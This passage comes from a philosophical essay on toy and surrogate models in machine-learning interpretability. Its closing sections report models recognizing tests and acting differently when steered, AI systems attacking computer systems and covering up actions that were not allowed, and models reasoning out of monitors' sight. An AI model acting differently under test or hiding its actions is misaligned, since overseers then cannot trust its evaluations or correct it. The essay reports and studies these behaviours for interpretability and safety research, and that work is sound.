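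Sullivan thinks researchers know enough about a network's general workings, partly because saliency maps can show which parts of an image most affected the network's output. Räz and Beisbart answer that each map covers only a single image. Some widely used methods for making such maps have also failed basic tests of whether the map changes when researchers scramble the network's weights or training data.

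Without this knowledge, researchers may not notice that a model makes good predictions for the wrong reasons. One neural network predicted very accurately which pneumonia patients were likely to die, but it rated patients with asthma as low risk. Their risk was low because of the treatment hospitals were already giving them. A hospital that used the ratings to decide who needed treatment could have endangered these patients.

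Sullivan describes this as a mismatch between the model and its intended target. The network had found a real pattern in patients' risk under existing treatment, but doctors wanted to know who needed treatment. Räz and Beisbart take cases of this kind to show that researchers need to understand the model itself. Both descriptions seem right, because to find the fault, someone had to know both that the network gave asthma patients low scores and that hospitals were already treating them.

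Räz and Beisbart conclude that link uncertainty and understanding of the model can't be neatly separated. Sullivan allows that researchers may need to know something about how a model works to reduce link uncertainty, though she thinks they generally know enough. The pneumonia case suggests this is too optimistic. But she is right that looking inside the model is not sufficient. Someone who understood every weight in Deep Patient would still not know whether a blood test detects a disease early or only reflects a doctor's suspicion.

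### Simple stand-ins for opaque models

Computer scientists often try to make an opaque model understandable by building a surrogate model, a simpler model whose outputs are meant to approximate the original's for each input. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez calls the simplest surrogates toy surrogate models. These are short lists of rules or small decision trees, which lead to an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. He thinks they can help people without technical training.

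One of his examples comes from Bastani and colleagues, who started with an opaque model that classified patients as having a high or low risk of type 2 diabetes. The model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers extracted a single tree from it, which predicted risk less well than the forest but better than other simple models.

*Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* gives the standard definitions of two measures for judging such rules. Fidelity is how closely their outputs match the opaque model's, and accuracy is how well they predict the correct answers for new cases. Páez's examples don't always distinguish the two. He describes a checklist by Jung and colleagues for deciding whether to release defendants before trial, which used only a defendant's age and any previous failure to appear in court but did as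 well as random forests that used 64 features. This shows that the checklist is accurate, but not that it has high fidelity, because two equally accurate models can make mistakes about different people.

High fidelity is not enough either. Suppose a bank uses an opaque model that approves every loan applicant in district A and rejects every applicant in district B. An analyst who doesn't know this looks at 1,000 decisions and proposes a simple rule that approves anyone who earns more than 30,000 a year.

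| | Earns more than 30,000 | Earns 30,000 or less |
|---|---|---|
| District A | 570 people: both approve | 30 people: only the model approves |
| District B | 20 people: only the rule approves | 380 people: both reject |

The rule agrees with the model in 570 + 380 = 950 cases, so its fidelity is 95%. But the rule implies that the 380 people whom both reject could get a loan by earning more, which would not help any of them because the model does not use income. The high fidelity also depends on most people in district A being richer. If half the applicants lived in each district and half of each group earned more than 30,000, it would fall to 50%.

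DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, describes calculating fidelity separately for each outcome when one outcome is much more common than the other. This would show the flaw in a rule that imitates a model rejecting 95% of applicants by rejecting everyone, but not in the income rule, which agrees with 95% of the model's approvals and 95% of its rejections.

Researchers therefore also need to compare how the two models reach their outputs. *Beyond Prediction Similarity* proposes a measure for this that uses SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a particular output. SHAP should attribute the bank model's output entirely to the district and the rule's entirely to income. But Páez notes that SHAP can itself give misleading results. A more direct test is to change one input at a time and run the model again. Moving an applicant's income across the 30,000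 threshold never changes the model's decision but always changes the rule's.

### What a non-expert understands

Páez thinks toy surrogates give objectual understanding, which means understanding how the parts of a thing are related and how it works as a whole. On his account, understanding an opaque model in this way means knowing its main features and how they affect its output, and being able to match those features to things in the real world. For example, a patient might learn from the diabetes tree that lower cholesterol together with less smoking often changes the classification from high to low risk.

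In his view, a surrogate has to approximate the opaque model's performance reasonably well, but it doesn't have to be a true description of that model. User studies also have to show that people understand the surrogate. He measures their understanding by what they can do, including whether they can say how the output would change with different inputs.

Páez also argues that the usual justifications for idealizations don't apply to surrogates. McMullin's strategy of restoring the missing details fails, he says, because it would turn the surrogate back into the opaque model. Minimalism fails because many different surrogates may be equally good, and he thinks there is no known truth we could use to choose between them.

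Neither argument seems decisive. Astronomers can add Jupiter to the one-planet model without adding every other body in the solar system, and the analyst can replace income with district in the loan rule, which raises the rule's fidelity to 100% without complicating it. Several surrogates may fit the same 1,000 decisions, but which inputs the bank's model uses is still a matter of fact, and the analyst can rule out some surrogates by running the model on altered applications.

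Whether a surrogate gives how-actually or how-possibly understanding of the opaque model depends on these further tests. Let p be the fact that the model rejected an applicant, and q the fact that the applicant earned too little. A fidelity of 95% supports ◇(p because q), since a model that used income could have made nearly the same decisions, but "p because q" is false. The income rule also fails Páez's own standard, because people who rely on it will wrongly predict what would happen if an applicant earned more.

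In Bastani and colleagues' user study, participants answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the decision tree than with a list of rules. This is evidence that the tree is easy to use. But unless researchers check the answers against the forest, the study tests how well people understand the tree, not the forest it imitates.

If a surrogate uses the same inputs as the opaque model and responds to changes in them the same way, it can give a how-actually explanation of the model's outputs, at least in outline. Patients still could not use that explanation alone to decide what to do about their health. The diabetes tree may correctly show that the forest gives a lower score to people who smoke less, but medical evidence is needed to establish whether smoking less would lower their risk of diabetes.

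### Simplicity and grasp

Toy surrogates are clearly simple enough to count as toy models. Sullivan acknowledges that trained models are complex, and bases her comparison with toy models on their idealizations and their role in science. But her examples, such as Deep Patient, are not simple enough to meet Reutlinger and colleagues' definition of a toy model, because a deep network can have hundreds of millions of weights.

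The difference also affects understanding. If understanding requires grasping the model, as Reutlinger and colleagues hold, Deep Patient is too complex to give any understanding of disease, even if researchers removed all link uncertainty. Sullivan would reject this requirement, since she thinks it is enough to know in general terms how the network works.

A small decision tree is much easier to grasp, but trees can quickly become unmanageable as they grow. Páez thinks only user studies can show when a tree is too large to be a toy model. Such studies are uncommon. In a survey he cites, only 36 of 117 papers evaluating a related way of explaining opaque models included a user study.

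Researchers could build a decision tree that imitates Deep Patient to try to make the network easier to understand. To learn about disease from the tree, they would need evidence that it responds to medical records as the network does, and separate evidence that the patterns in the network reflect the causes of disease.

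## How researchers argue from small networks to large ones

A toy network and a large network may behave alike for different reasons. Similarly, a rule based on income can match 95% of a bank model's loan decisions even though the model uses only the applicant's district. Researchers have several ways to check whether the reasons differ, but they disagree about how much effort to spend on toy networks.

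Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful to a network if it leads to the same outputs. To be explanatorily faithful, it must also match the steps in between, so the activations sᵢ it implies at each layer i must be close to the network's real activations xᵢ for the kind of data in question. An explanation taken from a toy network may be behaviourally faithful to a large model without being explanatorily faithful to it.

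### Simple networks and simple data

The physicist Ziming Liu, who worked on the study of clocks and pizzas, thinks the term "toy model" is ambiguous in machine learning. In physics, nature supplies the data and only the model can be simple. Machine learning researchers can also design their data. Liu, in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (2026), therefore treats the network and the data separately:

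| | Simple data | Complex data |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network | Much of machine learning theory; small transformers that learn modular addition | Small transformers trained on ordinary text |
| Complex network | Large language models trained on carefully controlled tasks | Mainstream AI |

Liu counts every combination except mainstream AI as a toy model. He uses the term more broadly than Reutlinger and colleagues do, since a large language model is not simple, regardless of its training data.

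Different combinations of network and data suit different questions. Researchers can use a simple network to test whether complex data have a certain property. For example, if a network designed to respect a certain symmetry fits the data well, the data probably have that symmetry. The researchers who discovered induction heads also combined a simple network with complex data, but they did so to understand larger transformers.

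### Changing one thing at a time

One objection to toy models is that a result may hold in the real model for other reasons. Liu responds by proposing interpolation, which means building a path from the toy model to the real one. Researchers change one feature of the network or the data at a time, in small steps, and watch the behaviour. If they fully understand the toy model and the real model behaves differently, the behaviour must change somewhere along the path, gradually or suddenly. Liu expects to learn the most at that point, because researchers still understand the behaviour on one side of it.

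One of his examples concerns a diffusion model, a network that learns to generate images by removing noise. The model showed an unexpected behaviour on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A student reproduced it with a small network trained on points in a plane. But it was unclear whether the mechanism was the same, and the quantity the student measured in the toy model did not carry over to the real one.

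The student had simplified both the network and the data. Liu recommended keeping the original type of network and replacing the photographs with one typical image from each class, ten in all. If the behaviour still appears, it doesn't depend on the variety of the photographs. The researchers can then add images until each class has all 5,000 of its training photographs. If the behaviour disappears at 100 images per class, they know where to look for the reason. Liu uses the example to teach a method and does not report the outcome.

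Researchers can also start with a complex case and simplify it. In another of Liu's projects, a student built a simple dataset to reproduce a strange behaviour, but the model behaved differently on it, and making the dataset more complex didn't help. The researchers then noticed that they could make the real data simpler by adjusting a parameter.

Interpolation resembles the way astronomers add planets to the one-planet model, but researchers have no theory to predict the effect of each addition. They can therefore easily misread the step at which something changes. Suppose they start with a linear network whose features are always active. Superposition appears only after they have both made the features rare and added a ReLU. If they credit whichever change they made last, the cause they name will depend on the order they chose.

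The behaviour may also stay the same along the whole path while the mechanism changes. Networks that add numbers, for example, can give correct answers throughout the range between the "clock" and "pizza" algorithms. Researchers therefore have to examine both the mechanism and the behaviour at each step.

### Tests in the large model

Researchers can't retrain a large language model for every step between a toy model and a large one, so they also test toy explanations on models that are already trained. For example, they can use the toy model to predict a number and then measure it in the large model. If they fix the prediction in advance, they can't adjust the toy model until it fits. Modellers made that kind of adjustment when they gave trading agents different savings rates to obtain a power law.

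A successful prediction supports a mechanism more strongly when rival mechanisms make the result less likely. Suppose the observed result has a probability of 0.8 under mechanism A and 0.1 under mechanism B. Observing it then multiplies the odds of A against B by eight. If the probability is 0.8 under both, the odds don't change. Liu, Liu and Gore derived a scaling exponent from superposition, but other mechanisms predict the same exponent, so observing it is weaker evidence for superposition.

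Interventions inside the large model give more direct evidence of causes. In a 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Neel Nanda describes activation patching, a common method. A researcher asks a model which sport Babe Ruth played, but replaces the activations in one part of the network with those recorded when the model was asked the same question about Michael Jordan. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that part carries information the model uses to answer.

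This does not settle how the model uses the information. Nanda's example is a study in which researchers altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model also gave train directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower, as it might if the researchers had replaced a stored fact. But they may only have added a signal strong enough to override the old one. In later tests, mentioning the Eiffel Tower could make an altered model answer "Rome" even when asked where Barack Obama was born, which suggests that the edit had added an overly strong signal rather than corrected a fact.

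Experiments that disable a part have the opposite weakness, because other parts may compensate for the loss.

Comparing models of different sizes can show whether a mechanism becomes more or less important as networks grow. In a small language model, disabling induction heads had a similar effect to disabling function-vector heads, but in larger models the effects were very different. The trend may change beyond the largest model tested, and developers often change the data and the training method along with the size, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

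### A rival to superposition

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire has used networks of several sizes to compare superposition with another explanation. He and Chris Olah found the car circuit in InceptionV1 that first suggested superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata writes that he now thinks they misread the circuit, because no later neuron recovers the car from the dog-detecting neurons that were supposed to store it.

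He argues that the last layer of InceptionV1 was hard to interpret because of faults in the network's design, which weak interpretability tools exaggerated. When he retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, where almost none had been before. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, an improvement that added no neurons should not have removed it.

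Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. If superposition were the cause, smaller networks should combine more unrelated features. He found instead that the smaller networks' neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars, while larger networks had separate neurons for different kinds of car. He attributes most of the remaining neurons with several meanings to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually comes to respond to more related things. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

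This is serious evidence against the usual explanation of InceptionV1, because the experiment changes the supposed cause and observes the effect. It is not decisive, because a better design may also change which features the network learns. In the toy model, superposition depends on the features as well as the space. The results also depend on what counts as one meaning. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), Cammarata now describes the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of pointed objects, which also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face. A broad enough description can fit almost any set of images, and annotators have found patterns even in sentences that activate random directions in a language model. A better test would be to use the description to predict the neuron's response to new images.

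According to the same article, Cammarata, working with AI tools, found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons. Nanda objects that researchers may be able to understand some of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee a complete picture, because the neuron may do something else in combination with others.

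### Whether to begin with toy models

Nanda has criticised researchers who develop elegant theories with toy models but never check whether real language models work that way. He thinks that real models are messy and that a research plan should include a test on the models people care about.

His own experience shows that researchers can misinterpret even small networks. Two later papers corrected the 2023 paper in which he and his co-authors extended the rotation algorithm to all groups. He told Wiblin, "I think I believe the third paper, but I'm not entirely sure."

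Nanda's team at Google DeepMind takes a stricter position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), recommending that exploratory research start in settings that resemble important aspects of future AI systems. It excludes toy models and very small language models such as GPT-2 Small, because researchers may study quirks that don't generalize. The team accepts that projects that use them can be excellent, but holds these projects to a higher standard, requiring a convincing larger goal and a concrete task that measures progress towards it.

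The team had also given up on reverse-engineering whole networks. Sparse autoencoders still left much of the activations unexplained, interventions were hard to interpret because parts of a network compensate for one another, and newer models are more complex because they reason at length and use tools. Meanwhile, partial understanding had proved useful. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognizing tests. Researchers subtracted from its activations a direction associated with being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived this direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without a full account of how the model recognizes a test.

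In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda says his hopes for the field have moved from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". He no longer expects interpretability to prove that a model is not deceptive, and doubts that any other method could. But he expects interpretability to help researchers test and monitor models and investigate incidents.

Researchers who defend toy models start by pointing out that it is difficult to find any mechanism in a large network. Anthropic's interpretability team, writing on its website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, introduced its toy models of superposition as systems in which the origins of polysemanticity "can be fully understood". Liu cites his doctoral supervisor Max Tegmark's advice to keep turning to simpler things until one reaches something one can begin to understand. Liu proposes cataloguing how simple networks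 behave on simple data, then studying complex networks on simple data, and only then turning to real data. He expects the second stage to be almost trivial after the first, because researchers will be combining parts they already understand and correcting for how those parts interact.

That seems too optimistic. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026), an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that methods that worked on artificially simple networks failed on real language models in 2024 and 2025. But some discoveries, such as induction heads, have carried over, and without the two-layer transformer, researchers might not have known what to look for in larger models. Nanda's criticism applies mainly to researchers who stop once they know what to look for, because that knowledge does not establish how much the mechanism contributes.

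### What makes an explanation of a network good

Researchers can also disagree about a single network after testing it thoroughly, as they did over rotations and cosets. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use this dispute to argue that the field needs common standards for choosing between explanations. They collect properties that they consider signs that an explanation is true, and call these properties explanatory virtues.

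Accuracy is the probability that an explanation E gives to the data it was built to explain, P(x | E). Fruitfulness is the probability it gives to data that researchers obtain later. An explanation of a toy network may be very accurate, but it is fruitful only if it also predicts new data well, and data from a larger network are a hard test.

Another virtue, co-explanation, measures how well an explanation connects separate observations:

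log [P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E))]

Suppose we divide a network's training into ten equal periods, and induction heads and in-context learning both appear in the fourth. An explanation in which the two events are unrelated and equally likely in any period gives this result a probability of 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100. An explanation in which they always appear together gives it a probability of 1/10. The first explanation has a co-explanation of zero, and the second has a co-explanation of log 10. However, an explanation in which induction heads cause in-context learning scores the same as one in which something else causes both, and only an intervention could distinguish them.

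Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be falsifiable and, following the physicist David Deutsch, hard to vary. They define an explanation as hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

log P(x | E) − k(E)

where k(E) is the explanation's complexity. This penalizes exceptions that researchers add only to rescue an explanation. For example, suppose that an explanation gave an observed result a probability of 1/32, and that an added exception raises this to nearly 1. With logarithms to base 2, the first term rises by 5 bits. If it takes 20 bits to state the exception, the total falls by 15. But if the same addition corrects ten such results, the total rises by 30, and researchers should keep it.

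The calculation requires a measure of complexity, and there are several. An addition table for single digits is complex if we count its 100 entries, but simple if we measure the shortest program that generates it, which fits on one line. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list a clear definition of simplicity among the field's open tasks. They also find that current methods often neglect unification and general laws. A general law of neural networks would be especially valuable for toy models, because it could justify their idealizations as Newton's laws justify those of the one-planet model.

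They compare four methods and consider compact proofs promising because these take many of the virtues into account. A compact proof guarantees a minimum level of performance for a network without checking every input. Checking every input to a network that adds modulo 113 means running all 12,769 pairs. A shorter proof has to use some regularity in how the network works, so its length and the strength of its guarantee measure how much the researchers have understood.

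Simplicity is less clearly a sign of truth here. Training rewards a network for a low loss, and sometimes for small weights, but not for using a method that people can describe briefly. A preference for simple explanations could lead researchers to see one elegant algorithm where a language model uses many overlapping rules. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that mechanistic interpretability depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalize. They call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Success with toy networks gives it only limited support, because researchers chose many of those networks for being easy to understand.

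### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced much of the work on superposition and induction heads, has also moved away from seeking a complete account of networks. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has turned to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalize.

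AI systems have already misbehaved in serious ways, including by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up actions that were not allowed, and investigators need to know what led a model to act as it did. Newer models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so developers may miss problems if they read only the written reasoning. Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving practical. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

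*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of these tools. One language model turns an activation vector into a written description, and a second turns the description back into a vector. The researchers train the two together so that the reconstructed vector matches the original. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had recognized a test but its output did not mention it.

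The training rewards accurate reconstruction, so a description could contain false statements and still score well. The researchers therefore checked their audit findings with other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents did better than agents without it. Google DeepMind says deliberately altered models may be too artificial for exploratory research. But they are useful for testing a tool because, as with the toy models of superposition, the researchers know the right answer.
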